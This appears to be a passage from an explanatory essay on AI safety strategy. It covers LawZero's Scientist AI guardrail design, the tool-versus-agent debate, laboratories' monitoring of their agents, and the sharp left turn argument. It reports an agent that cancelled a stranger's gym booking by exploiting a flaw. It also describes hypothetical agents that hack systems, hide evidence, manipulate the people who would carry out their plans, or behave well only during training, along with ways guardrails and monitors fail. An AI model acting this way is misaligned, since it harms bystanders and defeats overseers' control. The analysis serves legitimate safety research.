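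That figure, which Bengio and colleagues offer only as an illustration, depends almost entirely on the assumption that errors are independent. Neural networks tend to make related errors together. A single mistaken belief, such as that agreeing with a delusion comforts people, could produce thousands of the misjudgements at once. The paper's appendix acknowledges that harmful errors can become much less rare if they line up with ways in which networks can easily vary, which is a version of this problem. To counter it, the design gives safety questions substantial weight in training. A mistaken belief of this kind then lowers the Predictor's accuracy, and training tends to correct it, but only if the training questions expose the belief.

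The argument that *C* is small depends on consequence-invariance. Because training doesn't reward outcomes, it doesn't directly select for the rare dangerous Predictors and could favour them only by accident. This is a good reason to expect less danger than from reinforcement learning, but it doesn't quantify *C*.

Some critics doubt that the protection would survive a large increase in capability. In a forum discussion of a proposal of this kind, raymond d called the direction promising but thought the proposal drew too sharp a line between agents and non-agents. raymond d added that a superintelligent system might be able to choose among several entirely consistent sets of answers, and that people couldn't tell whether it was doing so. LawZero does treat agency as a matter of degree, and the single best solution should leave the system no freedom to choose. If a system doesn't reach that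 solution, the defence depends on *C* and *R*.

A related problem is that a model's answers might not reveal all the information it contains. The Explainer makes this less likely, because the system must put its intermediate reasoning into words, and reasons that don't support a conclusion should make its probabilities inconsistent. But Bengio and colleagues accept that a network could encode information it cannot put into words. The dispute over whether a goal-directed process could form inside a predictor in this way extends well beyond their design.

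### Three uses

In 2025, Bengio and colleagues proposed using Scientist AI to speed up scientific research, to check the actions of less trustworthy agents, and to help build superintelligent systems more safely. For research, they argue that a system can use its predictions to design experiments without being an agent. It could estimate what result each theory predicts, and a scientist could then run an experiment for which the predictions differ. Fornasiere and colleagues explain that if two theories fit the past data equally well, the system would average over them. It would have no drive to find out which is right, so that curiosity has to come from people.

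The Predictor's second use is as a guardrail on agents, on the assumption that companies will build them anyway. *From AGI to ASI* identifies economic pressure to reduce human supervision as a major driver of autonomy. A guardrail would let companies run agents with fewer human checks. The agent proposes an action, the Predictor estimates the probability of various harms, and ordinary software blocks the action if the estimate is too high.

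Lu and Bengio (2026), in *AI Safety*, describe the kind of incident a guardrail might catch. According to press reports, an Australian man asked an AI agent whether it could move him up from fourth place on the waiting list for a gym class. The agent discovered that the booking system did not check who was cancelling a reservation, and tested this by removing the first person on the waiting list. The man asked it to reverse the change, but it could not. To help here, a Predictor would need to recognise that the command was likely to cancel a stranger's booking, which does not require a theory of ethics.

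### An average and a worst case

Suppose an agent wants to install a software patch at a hospital, and the guardrail blocks any action with more than a 0.01 probability of causing serious harm. Three theories about the patch are consistent with the evidence:

| Theory | Weight | Probability of harm if true | Contribution to the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| The patch works as intended | 0.70 | 0.001 | 0.0007 |
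| The patch works but slows some machines | 0.25 | 0.002 | 0.0005 |
| The patch conflicts with the software that runs the wards | 0.05 | 0.4 | 0.0200 |

The average is 0.0212, more than twice the limit, so the guardrail blocks the patch. A system that relied on only the most likely theory would estimate the risk at 0.001 and install the patch. The least likely theory contributes about 94% of the estimated risk, which is why Bengio and colleagues care so much about not discarding unlikely theories.

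But averaging has a weakness. If the weight of the third theory fell to 0.02 and that of the first rose to 0.73, the average would be 0.0092 and the patch would go ahead, despite a one-in-fifty chance that a theory that makes harm quite likely is correct. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024), by Bengio and several collaborators, therefore develops a more cautious rule that uses the highest probability of harm under any sufficiently plausible theory.

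The critical note *A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary* summarises the paper's two main results. The first applies when observations are independent and come from the same source. As they accumulate, the weights concentrate on the true theory, and the cautious estimate eventually becomes an upper bound on the true probability of harm. The second result doesn't require independence and holds at all times at once, at a confidence level the designer chooses.

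The second result relies on the fact that Bayesian updating seldom lowers the true theory's weight by much. If *w* is that theory's weight before any data, the chance that its weight ever falls to *δ* × *w* or lower is at most *δ*. A guardrail can therefore keep every theory whose current weight is above *δ* × *w* and use the highest harm probability among them as its risk estimate. With probability at least 1 − *δ*, the true theory is always in that group, so the real risk is never higher than the estimate.

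If the three theories in the hospital case started with equal weights and one of them is true, 95% confidence means a *δ* of 0.05 and a cut-off of about 0.017. All three theories pass, so the cautious estimate is 0.4, and it would stay there even if the third theory's weight fell to 0.02. At 80% confidence, the cut-off would be about 0.067. The third theory would drop out, the estimate would fall to 0.002, and the guardrail would allow the patch. Requiring higher confidence blocks more actions, many of them harmless.

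The bounds hold only under strict assumptions. The system must consider the true theory and give it positive weight from the start. The theories must be countable, meaning they could in principle be numbered in a list. Harm must be a yes-or-no event to which every theory assigns a probability. *A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary* objects that the first assumption cannot be checked independently. To verify that the system's theories include a correct account of everything relevant to harm, one would already need to know that the system understands the world well enough to be safe. If the assumption fails, the theorem provides no weaker guarantee.

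The 2026 design answers part of this objection by giving some positive weight to any theory that can be written in ordinary language, mathematics or computer code, which includes every known scientific theory. But because the weights shrink exponentially with a theory's length, a true but complicated theory may start with a tiny *w*. The cut-off would then be tiny as well, and until a great deal of evidence had accumulated, the guardrail would have to take into account many far-fetched theories, some of which would predict disaster from almost anything. A real system would also have only a neural network's approximation of the weights. The bounds are better read as a specification of what a trustworthy guardrail should compute than as a guarantee about one that could be built today.

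### Can a guardrail keep up with an agent?

Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) raise two objections to using Scientist AI as a guardrail in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*. They prove, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that some models could produce harmful outputs that no efficient filter can tell from safe ones, even if the filter has more computing power than the model. They also point out that Bengio and colleagues expect a guardrail to need as much intelligence as the agent it checks, which raises the question of why people who had a trustworthy system that capable would use the untrustworthy one.

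The theorem rules out a filter that works on every possible model, but Ball and colleagues built the models for their proofs and accept that such models may be contrived. A guardrail could still stop most of the harmful actions that real agents propose.

LawZero's design suggests an answer to the second objection. Fornasiere and colleagues compare its two components to a prover and a verifier in computer science, where a limited but trustworthy verifier can make good use of a powerful but untrusted prover. An agent might be better at finding a clever plan, but the Predictor only has to judge that plan. This works best if harm is easier to recognise than to devise, which is true of the gym booking but may not be true of a long scheme whose steps each look harmless.

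Bengio and colleagues recognize the problem with long schemes. Their 2026 guardrail compares the odds of harm if the system releases an answer with the odds if it withholds it, and they note that many individually acceptable releases could add up to an unacceptable risk. They suggest a total risk budget that each release draws down, but leave the details to future work. The rule also treats inaction as the safe default, but withholding a security patch, which Lu and Bengio use as an example of an action for a Predictor to assess, can leave a hospital open to attack.

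The guardrail also needs a definition of harm. Bengio and colleagues admit that a definition that could withstand determined optimization would arguably solve the alignment problem by itself. They think a less robust definition is enough for a guardrail, because the Predictor isn't trained to get around it and can consider several readings of an ambiguous phrase and act on the more cautious ones. But an agent that can try many plans against the guardrail would still be searching for gaps.

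Lu and Bengio make the Predictor one of several layers of protection, alongside limits on an agent's permissions and network access, independent checks, and monitoring that the agent cannot see or alter. In the gym case, a booking system that checked who was cancelling would have prevented the problem without any AI.

### What LawZero has built and tested

In late November 2026, LawZero's research page listed the 2025 proposal, the non-technical account of the design and an experiment on existing language models. The formal paper with the safety theorem had appeared in the summer. None of these works reports results from a trained Scientist AI. Fornasiere and colleagues wrote in March 2026 that they were evaluating each component at increasing scales. The formal paper specifies what contextualization must achieve but gives no finished method.

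*Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations* (Fornasiere, Bronzi and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that concerns a reason to distrust current models. The researchers disturbed the internal signals of eight models, with between 8 and 36 billion parameters, while the models processed a chosen sentence. They used either random noise or dropout, a technique that switches off random parts of a network and that developers sometimes use during training. All eight models could easily detect the disturbance and identify the affected sentence, often with perfect accuracy. Most had difficulty telling noise from dropout, but could learn to do so from examples in the prompt.

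A model that can recognise dropout might be able to tell when it is in training, and a model with goals could then behave well during training and stop afterwards. This supports LawZero's case for a system with no goals to protect, but it isn't evidence that LawZero can build one.

The 2026 paper describes experiments that could prove the design wrong. Researchers could ask a Predictor matched questions about whether a claim is true and whether a certain person would assert it. They would then check whether it distinguishes the two in subjects where it has seen few established facts. They could also train many Predictors and search for dangerous ones among those with similar accuracy. Finding many would refute the claim that dangerous Predictors are rare, but finding none would not prove it.

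Cost is another obstacle, because the full design starts from a randomly initialized network and trains only on contextualized data. LawZero therefore cannot just convert a leading language model into a Scientist AI. Bengio and colleagues suggest retraining an existing model with their objective as a cheaper first experiment, but the safety argument would not cover the retrained model.

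## The case against relying on caps

A company that adopted LawZero's design would be selling a system that does not act, while its competitors sold agents. Some critics think this competitive pressure will undo any cap. Others think a cap on agency leaves the dangerous part of a system in place. The leading laboratories object because they think general agents are worth building and think they can make them safe as they go.

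### Why a tool might not stay a tool

Karnofsky thought a tool would be nearly as capable as an agent. The pseudonymous essayist Gwern Branwen disagreed in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016). The "want" in the title is a figure of speech for pressure on the people who build and buy these systems. Gwern made an economic argument, mainly about autonomy, and an argument about learning, which concerns agency.

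The economic argument is that AI agents can act better than systems that have to wait for a person. Suppose a company's security software recommends 200 actions a day, and an engineer spends three minutes checking each one, or ten hours in total. If the engineer overrules the software once a day and is right half the time, the company pays for twenty hours of checking to prevent one mistake. An attacker may need only seconds. A rival company that lets its software act immediately saves the wages and responds sooner. As the software improves, the engineer catches fewer mistakes, so the company has more reason to drop the check.

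The economic argument assumes that speed or volume matters, which is truer of network security than of choosing which drug to test in patients. It also assumes that the mistakes an engineer would catch cost the company less than the engineer does, and strict liability of the kind Aguirre proposes could change that. It assumes, too, that competitors are free to drop the engineer's check. A law that bound all of them would remove the advantage of dropping it, so the argument is much stronger against voluntary caps than against legal ones.

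The learning argument would still apply under such a law. Gwern argued that agents also become more intelligent than tools, because a system that is good at choosing actions can apply that skill to its own learning. It can choose which data to study, which experiments to run, how long to work on a question, when to consult a database, and even how to design its own network.

A program that chooses its own data may need far less of it. Suppose a chemist wants to know the temperature at which a compound breaks down, which could be anywhere between 0 and 1,000 degrees, and each test shows only whether a sample survived. A program that always tests the middle of the remaining range will find the answer to within a degree in ten tests, while one that learns from tests at random temperatures will need about 2,000, on average, to narrow it down as far.

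But the program that picks the middle temperature is a few lines of ordinary code, and a person could do the same by hand. Gwern's argument depends on cases where the useful choices are too numerous or too subtle for a person or a fixed rule, and there are surely many of these, especially among the choices a system makes while it computes. The argument also depends on a link between choosing computations and pursuing outcomes in the world, which is less convincing. A chess program makes many choices about which positions to examine, but it has no aims outside chess. LawZero's Explainer likewise chooses what the Predictor should consider, but it is not rewarded for what happens afterwards. Gwern's argument is therefore a good reason to expect entirely passive systems to fall behind, but a weaker reason to expect their replacements to have long-range goals.

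*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) claims more broadly that tools evolve toward agency because complex real-world tasks require autonomous optimization under uncertainty. Sending an already written email takes one step, but getting a late supplier to deliver by Friday may take a dozen, each depending on how the supplier responded to the last. How much agency helps with such tasks in practice is an empirical question.

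A cap on generality could also be unstable because language models have gained unplanned abilities as developers made them larger. If breadth always comes with scale, developers who scale up their models cannot choose to leave it out. *Is generality just a bag of capabilities*, a post on the forum LessWrong, questions this inference. Scaling might produce a system that can do many things but lacks the ability to keep extending its skills to unfamiliar situations. That ability is the kind of generality that might lead to a system improving itself, so a cap could still be worth having even if breadth is unavoidable.

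### A dangerous plan on paper

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the institute Karnofsky was criticizing, answered him in *Reply to Holden on "Tool AI"* (2012). Yudkowsky argued that an AI that did for every problem what Google Maps does for driving would need four abilities that nobody had explained how to build. It would have to understand what its user wants, predict the consequences of actions, find a good plan without examining every possible one, and explain the plan to the user. These tasks are manageable for driving directions because the driver mostly wants to arrive soon and can see whether the route makes sense.

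Human review is much harder for a system that recommends a DNA sequence and reports that the resulting protein will cure cancer. Its users couldn't work out whether the protein would fold as the system predicted. Asking for the reasons might not help either, because they could be as hard to follow as those of Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, which chose its moves by searching an enormous tree of possible continuations. A plan also has far more consequences than anybody could read about, so the system must select which ones to mention, and it can't do this well unless it already knows what people care about. Human approval is therefore least informative when the tool is furthest beyond human ability. People could still test the protein in a laboratory, so the objection has less force against plans that can be tested safely in small pieces.

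Yudkowsky extended the argument in a written conversation with the AI researcher Richard Ngo in September 2021. Ngo suggested that people might build systems that understand the world much better than humans do but are much less agentic. Yudkowsky replied that the danger comes from the search itself. To solve a hard problem, a system has to look through possible outputs, predict where each would lead, and select one that scores well. For a system that designs molecular machines, he saw no obvious difference in safety between letting it send DNA sequences straight to a laboratory and having users read the sequences and retype them into an email.

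Soares explained in his notes on the conversation why such a plan could be dangerous no matter what produced it. He imagined a plan for a start-up that would succeed virtually every time somebody followed it. The plan would need ways to deal with the world's many surprises, including instructions for identifying competitors and putting pressure on their weak points. It would keep correcting its course toward one outcome. It would also correct for people who tried to stop or redirect it, unless it made a special exception for them. Yudkowsky thinks such exceptions are hard to build in because they conflict with the property that makes the plan work.

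This argument does not show that the plan would aim at the wrong outcome. If a user asks for a cure and the system searches for plans that lead to one, the plan aims at what the user asked for. Harm could still come from side effects the user didn't think to rule out, or from training. If developers reward plans that people approve of, a system may learn to produce plans that win approval instead of good ones, as Ngo recognized. LawZero's ban on rewarding answers for their effects addresses the training problem but not the side effects.

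### Ngo's counterarguments

Ngo thought Yudkowsky was relying too heavily on one abstraction. He distinguished between a system that reasons about how to reach a goal and one that uses such reasoning to choose its own actions. A system asked for the best plan in an imaginary situation must work out what would succeed there, but it need not be trying to achieve anything by answering. Yudkowsky agreed that this planner would be somewhat safer, if anyone could build it. But a user could describe the real world to the same unmodified system instead, and its answer would then be as dangerous as an agent's plan.

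Ngo also argued that humans are a misleading guide to how intelligence and ambition go together. Evolution shaped people to survive in harsh environments and compete with one another, and barely selected them for science. A network trained on scientific problems, by contrast, might become much better than people at science before it became good at seeking power. He gave the example of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, which could do some reasoning but soon became incoherent in longer pieces of work. He suggested that staying coherent over weeks might be a separate skill, which a system would lack if nobody trained it.

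In a later write-up, Ngo compared such systems to chimpanzees, which he thinks have reasonably general intelligence but are bad at science because evolution did not equip them to apply it there. An AI that had only learned to answer questions might similarly struggle to apply its intelligence to influencing the world. Beth Barnes, another researcher who commented on the draft, doubted the comparison. Predicting the world and influencing it seemed to her much more alike than surviving in chimpanzee society and doing science.

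Yudkowsky answered that skills overlap more than people expect. He compared a narrow AI to a system that learns to drive only red cars. Somebody could in principle build one that cannot drive blue cars, but the first good driver of red cars that training finds will be able to drive blue ones too. He called this a default rather than a law of nature. He thought people could build minds with almost any limitation they liked, given enough time and understanding, but he expected others to build something dangerous first.

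Ngo and Yudkowsky agreed on more than this suggests. Yudkowsky thought a superhuman theorem prover without agency was quite plausible, because a computer can check its proofs and the prover doesn't need to know anything about the physical world. He also accepted that analysing data from a particle collider that others had built and run would be safer than doing active science, which requires hypotheses about the world and plans for experiments. Both expected AI to progress in mathematics, so that progress doesn't settle their disagreement, which was about harder and more practical work such as designing molecular machines. Ngo asked whether training could produce a system that spent 99% of its effort on the problem and only 1% on manipulating the people who would carry out its plan. Yudkowsky replied that 1% would be lethal if the system could design such machines.

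Developers have since trained language models to work as agents, so GPT-3's incoherence is no longer very reassuring. This is consistent with Ngo's expectation that systems would acquire the skills developers train, but it makes his reasons for optimism depend on developers choosing not to train agency, which Gwern's economic argument makes doubtful. Ngo found Yudkowsky's account of search less persuasive after the debate than he had expected to. He still raised his estimate of the risk from AI, because the political measures he had been counting on looked harder than he had thought.

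### Why some would rather stop

If Yudkowsky is right, a cap has to meet two conflicting conditions. The system must be weak enough to be safe and strong enough to be worth building, which for him means able to stop anybody else from building a dangerous one. He could think of no task that met both conditions. Unlike a complete stop, a cap would also require developers to find the safe level, and they could not learn from mistakes as they usually do, because he expects no second try after the first serious mistake with a sufficiently capable system.

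In *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down* (2023), an article for *Time* magazine, Yudkowsky called for an indefinite worldwide ban on large training runs. He considered one exception, for AI systems trained only on problems in biology and biotechnology, without text from the internet, and not to the point where they could talk or plan. This exception would strictly cap both generality and agency. But he would drop it at once if it made the ban harder to agree on, because he thinks a simple rule has a better chance than a complicated one and the exception's benefits aren't worth the risk to the ban. He doesn't claim that every narrow system is dangerous.

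A ban needs enforcement as much as a cap does. In 2021, Ngo guessed that if the United States and China wanted to ban AI above a certain level of autonomy, the effort would be comparable to the fight against climate change. Yudkowsky thought that even preventing other countries from taking the lead in AI would take an effort closer to the First World War, including military threats against allies. He argues for stopping because he thinks nothing less would work, and he has never claimed that it would be easy.

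### The laboratories' case for building general agents

*Planning for AGI and beyond*, an early statement of OpenAI's strategy, argues that AGI could bring abundance, faster economic growth and new scientific knowledge, and that stopping its development forever is neither possible nor desirable. In *Governance of superintelligence*, Altman, Brockman and Sutskever add that superintelligence gets cheaper to build every year and that a growing number of organizations are trying to build it. They think stopping it would take something like a global surveillance regime, and that even this might fail.

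Agency is an explicit part of Google DeepMind's plan. Dragan, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Taking a responsible path to AGI*, expect AGI with agentic capabilities to understand, reason, plan and act autonomously, and to help with problems such as drug discovery and climate change. Their more specific examples are faster diagnosis, personalized learning and better access to information, none of which obviously requires an autonomous agent. Aguirre would reply that tools could provide most of these, as MAI-DxO is beginning to do for diagnosis. The case for general agents is stronger when the work consists of long sequences of actions, or when nobody knows in advance which skills a problem will need.

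The companies also argue that even if they cannot yet make such systems safe, they will learn how by building them. OpenAI wants to release successively more powerful systems and gain experience with each, so that society less often has only one chance to get things right. It argues that safety and capability often have to advance together, and reports that its best safety work has come from working with its most capable models. On this view, it would know less about how to control a strong model if it had stopped at a weaker one.

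Dragan and colleagues describe how DeepMind tries to prevent misalignment, such as an AI system that is asked to book cinema tickets and hacks into the ticketing system to take seats that other people already have. DeepMind uses AI systems to help people judge whether an answer or action is good, for instance by having the systems debate it, and trains on the resulting judgements. A separate AI monitor watches for actions that go wrong, and should reject any action it is unsure about or refer it for review. As part of its programme to build agents, DeepMind is also studying Myopic Optimization with Nonmyopic Approval, a modest restriction on agency that is meant to keep any long-term planning understandable to people.

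The step-by-step approach works only if lessons from weaker systems still apply to stronger ones, and in a sharp left turn they wouldn't. The companies can point out that nobody has shown that a sharp left turn will happen, and that a gradual approach would reveal many lesser problems. Yudkowsky would answer that those are not the problems that matter. The companies also have a great deal of money at stake, which is a reason to examine their arguments carefully but not to dismiss them.

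### What the companies have slowed down

In 2026 the same companies began to argue for slower development. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, reported that on a single Saturday in September the four biggest laboratories all endorsed slowing down. On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, until January.

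Amodei still opposes stopping or pausing AI development, which he calls "both infeasible and undesirable" (quoted in ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, 2026). He gives three reasons: authoritarian states must not build AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes that developers can build it safely. If Anthropic stopped believing this, he writes, it would stop development. None of these reasons is directly about caps. The worry about authoritarian states does apply to caps that would leave one side with weaker systems. But a well-chosen cap might preserve the benefits, and developers who believe they can make general agents safe could still build narrower systems until they have done so.

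Anthropic's measures limit the pace of development, not the design of its models. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) describes a further experiment in which Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on improving later models. This delay restricts one use of a general model. Amodei also wants the law to block models that reach certain capability thresholds unless safety and security have improved to match. Such a rule would be a conditional cap, which a developer could lift by doing enough safety work.

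OpenAI came closer to limiting agency, but only temporarily. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes its response to a security incident involving Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI immediately halted research runs in which its frontier models could execute code or use tools with internet access. Taking away those tools reduces what Chan and colleagues call directness of impact. But OpenAI restored a more limited form of code execution fairly quickly, then let other work resume as it met new security requirements. It also paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks.

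OpenAI now isolates its agents and monitors them more closely instead of placing a lasting limit on them. Detectors inspect a model's internal activity at every step and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. If these find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, they alert staff, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring uses about 20% as much computation as the activity it covers, which gives a rough idea of how much extra computation a company will accept to avoid capping its agents. A person can interrupt an agent but doesn't approve its actions in advance, and a fast agent could do a lot in half an hour.

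OpenAI has also proposed a cap on intelligence. In *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman call it imperative to keep building smarter AI, but want to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Lotz says these limits would change over time. Aguirre also counts limited intelligence as a protection, but he means systems too weak to do enormous damage, whereas OpenAI's limit would apply to systems already more capable than people. A system could stay within OpenAI's limit and still be fully general and autonomous.

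## Does the risk arise only in general reasoners?

OpenAI's proposed limit doesn't restrict breadth, but advocates of narrow systems think breadth creates much of the danger. They hope that capabilities can outrun alignment only in a system that can reason about almost anything, so a system without this ability would be safe from a sharp left turn however good it is at its job. Nate Soares set out the argument behind this hope in *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), when he ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He wasn't arguing for narrow systems, and his premises only partly support the case for them.

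### The argument, premise by premise

Soares expected that some team would eventually train a system whose skills carried over far enough beyond its training for it to master physics, bioengineering and psychology without practising each one. He also expected that the system's alignment, which had looked good until then, would not carry over.

He starts from the idea that skills in different fields share a common core. Working out what is true and finding a plan that succeeds take much the same skills in chemistry as in politics, so a system that gets better at them in one field gets better in others. Human brains, for example, did not evolve to design rockets, but people used them to get to the Moon.

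Feedback from the world also corrects mistakes about facts and methods. Suppose a system trained to run a chemistry laboratory predicts that a solvent boils at 80 degrees when it boils at 60. Its experiments boil over, and further training corrects the error. There is one right answer, and nearly all the evidence moves the system towards it, whatever wrong answer it started with.

Nothing comparable corrects wrong goals. Suppose the same system has learned to aim for clean inspection reports, when its developers wanted safe experiments. It can get the chemistry right and plan well, and no reaction will fail because its goal is wrong. Only the developers can correct the goal, and only if they notice a case where the two aims lead to different behaviour. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), a list of reasons to expect disaster, Yudkowsky writes that reality "hits back" at false beliefs but not at wrong goals.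 Soares concludes that once a system's skills start to generalise widely, they will generalise further than its alignment does.

These claims differ in what kind of system they require.

| Claim | Does it need generality? | Does it need agency? |
|---|---|---|
| Skills in different fields share a core | Yes | No, a predictive model could have the core too |
| The world corrects false beliefs | No | No |
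| The world corrects bad plans | No | Yes, or at least feedback on plans that somebody else carried out |
| Nothing comparable corrects wrong goals | No | Only enough for the system's behaviour to fit a goal |
| Skills spread to new fields further than alignment does | Yes | Not for the skills to spread, but yes for the system to pursue a wrong goal with them |

The claim about goals explains why a system would be misaligned at all, and it applies to narrow systems, such as the CoinRun agent that ran past its coin. Generality explains why a system's skills would still work in situations where nobody had checked its goal.

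Even a narrow AI can do more harm as it improves if its goal is wrong. Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022), in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, consider an agent that plans with two learned models. One predicts the results of each action, and the other scores those results. If the scores are biased, a better predictor can do harm, because the agent then plans more competently towards the wrong outcome. A hypothetical warehouse robot might score a floor as tidy when its camera sees no boxes. If it predicted poorly what the camera would see, it might push boxes around and sometimes put them away, but with better predictions it would hide them behind the shelves.

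The common core is harder to establish. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), an introduction to AI risk that Soares co-wrote, argues that systems with human-level generality would probably lead quickly to superintelligence. It cites board games and protein structures as precedents. In Go, programs went within a year from never winning a match against the weakest human professionals to never losing one against the best. This is good evidence that progress need not stop at human ability. But the programs were narrow, so their history shows how fast one skill can improve and is very little evidence about whether it spreads to others.

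Language models provide a more direct test of whether skills carry over better than alignment. *LLM Alignment--Utility Asymmetry under Semantic-Preserving Transformations* (2026) describes experiments that changed the form of models' inputs but kept their meaning. The models retained substantial competence on the transformed inputs, but they refused fewer harmful requests, abandoned well-supported answers more often when users pressed them to, and relied more on stereotypes when the evidence was ambiguous. The size of the effect varied across these three behaviours. This is the pattern Soares predicts, on a small scale. However, the models didn't gain any new capabilities, and failing to refuse a request is very different from pursuing a goal of one's own.

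*Safetywashing* (2024), a critique of safety benchmarks, lists the idea that capabilities might generalize further than alignment techniques among intuitive arguments it considers dubious. It found that scores on existing alignment tests largely rise with a model's general capabilities and the amount of computation used to train it. Soares could accept this result, because he expects alignment to fall behind capabilities in situations that nobody has trained or tested for, but that makes his claim difficult to check in advance.

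### What Krakovna and her colleagues changed

Victoria Krakovna and three colleagues at DeepMind reorganized the argument into three claims in *Refining the Sharp Left Turn threat model* (2022). The first is that capabilities will generalize far, including to fields for which nobody optimized the system. The second is that alignment techniques that worked before will fail when this happens. The third is that people will be unable to intervene, either because they don't notice in time or because they can't find new techniques fast enough. Krakovna and her colleagues treated two further claims as optional: that capabilities in different fields will all generalize at once, and that they will do so in a sudden jump.

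In this version of the argument, generality matters because nobody is going to train a system to disempower humanity. A system that could do it must have picked up the skills while learning something else, which a narrow system cannot do.

The argument is no reason to worry less about systems like Aguirre's expert virology AI, because their developers supply the dangerous skill directly. Likewise, a program built to find security flaws in software doesn't need knowledge of other fields to break into a hospital's computers.

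### What confines a narrow system

If Soares's argument succeeds, it shows that general reasoning would be dangerous, but not that everything else is safe. Narrow systems can end up with wrong goals, or at least behave as if they had them. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) cautions that researchers can't yet demonstrate conclusively that a system behaving this way in an experiment has learned a goal, and that a wrong goal is often hard to tell from a lack of skill. The case for narrow systems depends on the damage staying inside their domain.

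Langosco and colleagues observe in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that an agent capably pursuing an incorrect goal can use its skills to reach arbitrarily bad states. In the paper's coin game, the worst the agent can do is fail the level. It matters whether that limit comes from the system's knowledge, its actions or its setting.

A chess program has no representation of its opponent's bank account or of the computer it runs on, so nobody has to stop it from interfering with either. Giving it an internet connection would not change this, because the limit comes from what the program knows. A cap on generality aims to provide this kind of limit.

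Other systems are limited by the actions they can take. A trading program, for example, may only be able to place orders. But permissions can restrict a general model in the same way, and an engineer can widen them in an afternoon. A narrow range of actions can also have wide effects. Suppose a program that models only electricity balances supply and demand on a power grid. Its operators want a steady supply, but it has learned to keep its sensor readings steady, which amounts to the same thing in normal weather. In an unusual storm, it disconnects the districts where the readings swing most, cutting power to several hospitals.

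How much harm an error does depends on the setting, because people and other machines can catch the error or pass it on. A skin-lesion classifier that has learned to look for rulers does little harm while a dermatologist checks every photograph. If the clinic has let its dermatologists go, the same outputs could lead it to miss many cancers.

Limiting what a system knows makes the other limits more reliable. A general agent that lacks permission to do something may understand the people who granted its permissions, and could try to persuade them or look for a flaw in the software. The grid program has no concept of an operator, so it will not have prepared for engineers trying to switch it off after a blackout. Krakovna's claim that people can't step in is therefore much weaker for systems with narrow knowledge, except where the harm is over before anyone can react. These systems avoid the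 sharp left turn itself, but one with a wrong goal can still do as much damage as its connections allow.

### Whether developers could see the threshold

A developer who caps generality has to stop before skills begin to spread across fields, which requires knowing roughly where that point is. The claims that Krakovna and her colleagues treated as optional matter here. If skills spread gradually, one field after another, developers could train a system on some fields, test it on others, and stop when its performance in the untrained fields starts to climb. If skills spread in a sudden jump, the last test before the jump would give little warning, because its results would look much like those of the previous test.

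Progress in Go was discouragingly fast. Bensinger and colleagues point out that AlphaGo Zero, a later DeepMind program, went from no knowledge of the game to far beyond human level in three days. But this was progress within one field, and DeepMind was trying to achieve it, so it doesn't settle how suddenly a skill would spread to fields that nobody was aiming at.

Testing can only detect skills in the fields someone thought to test. A system might fail every test in chemistry and law while becoming good at something nobody tested for. A developer could leave a wide safety margin by building systems like AlphaFold, whose training data contain nothing about people or software. Anyone who starts with a large language model can't have that margin, because the model has already learned about both.

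### The analogy with human evolution

Soares illustrates capabilities outrunning alignment mainly with human evolution. Natural selection favoured our ancestors only for how well they passed on their genes. Apes ate because they were hungry and mated because it felt good, and in their surroundings these drives were good at spreading their genes. Humans then became able to reason generally and could work out what would spread their genes, but instead of adopting this as their aim, they kept their enjoyment of food and sex and invented condoms.

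Joe Carlsmith's *Scheming AIs* (2023) describes a thought experiment that brings out some differences between human evolution and AI training. Technology stays at its present level, and selection continues to act on people for vastly longer. People might come to value passing on their genes for its own sake, or to value something very close to it, such as having as many children as possible, or they might pursue genetic success as a means of gaining power for their other values. Carlsmith adds that a closer match to AI training would have selection act directly on brains from the start, instead of on the genomes that build them. Human values might then have been quite different by the time anyone understood evolution. In Soares's story, training more or less stops once people understand evolution, whereas an AI developer can continue training.

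Quintin Pope rejected the analogy altogether in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023). Evolution built brains that learned skills during a lifetime, rather than building in the skills directly. A brain that adjusted itself only once a second would do so about 800 million times in a 25-year human generation, which is one step of selection. But for most of our ancestors' history, nearly everything an individual learned died with it. Once people could pass on what they knew through language and culture, knowledge accumulated and human abilities grew rapidly, with little change in the brain.

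Pope thinks this explains the human jump, and that AI development has no similar store of wasted learning to draw on. Training stores what is learned directly in the network, and every copy of the network has it. To repeat the human jump, developers would have to build a second learning process inside their system without regard to human aims, give it billions of times more optimization than the outer process, and let it run unsupervised. He sees no reason they would do this.

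This is a strong objection to using evolution as evidence that a jump will come. It is a weaker objection to the claim that wrong goals go uncorrected, which experiments on actual AI systems support. Pope's explanation also suggests that developers should worry about something other than breadth, namely a system that keeps learning by itself and passes on what it learns faster than they can adjust its goals.

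Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies how the brain learns, took a similar view in *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse* (2025), a review of the dispute. He agrees that natural selection is a poor model of AI training, but thinks a version of the argument survives without it, based on what he calls autonomous learning. Over thousands of years, people developed mathematics, science and industry without being given the answers, because they could produce new ideas, judge which of them made sense, and build on those. An AI that could do the same would keep discovering options that its developers had never considered or given it feedback on, so it would constantly have to apply its goals to new cases. Byrnes also finds merit in the opposing view that alignment generalizes further than capabilities, so he treats the outcome as open.

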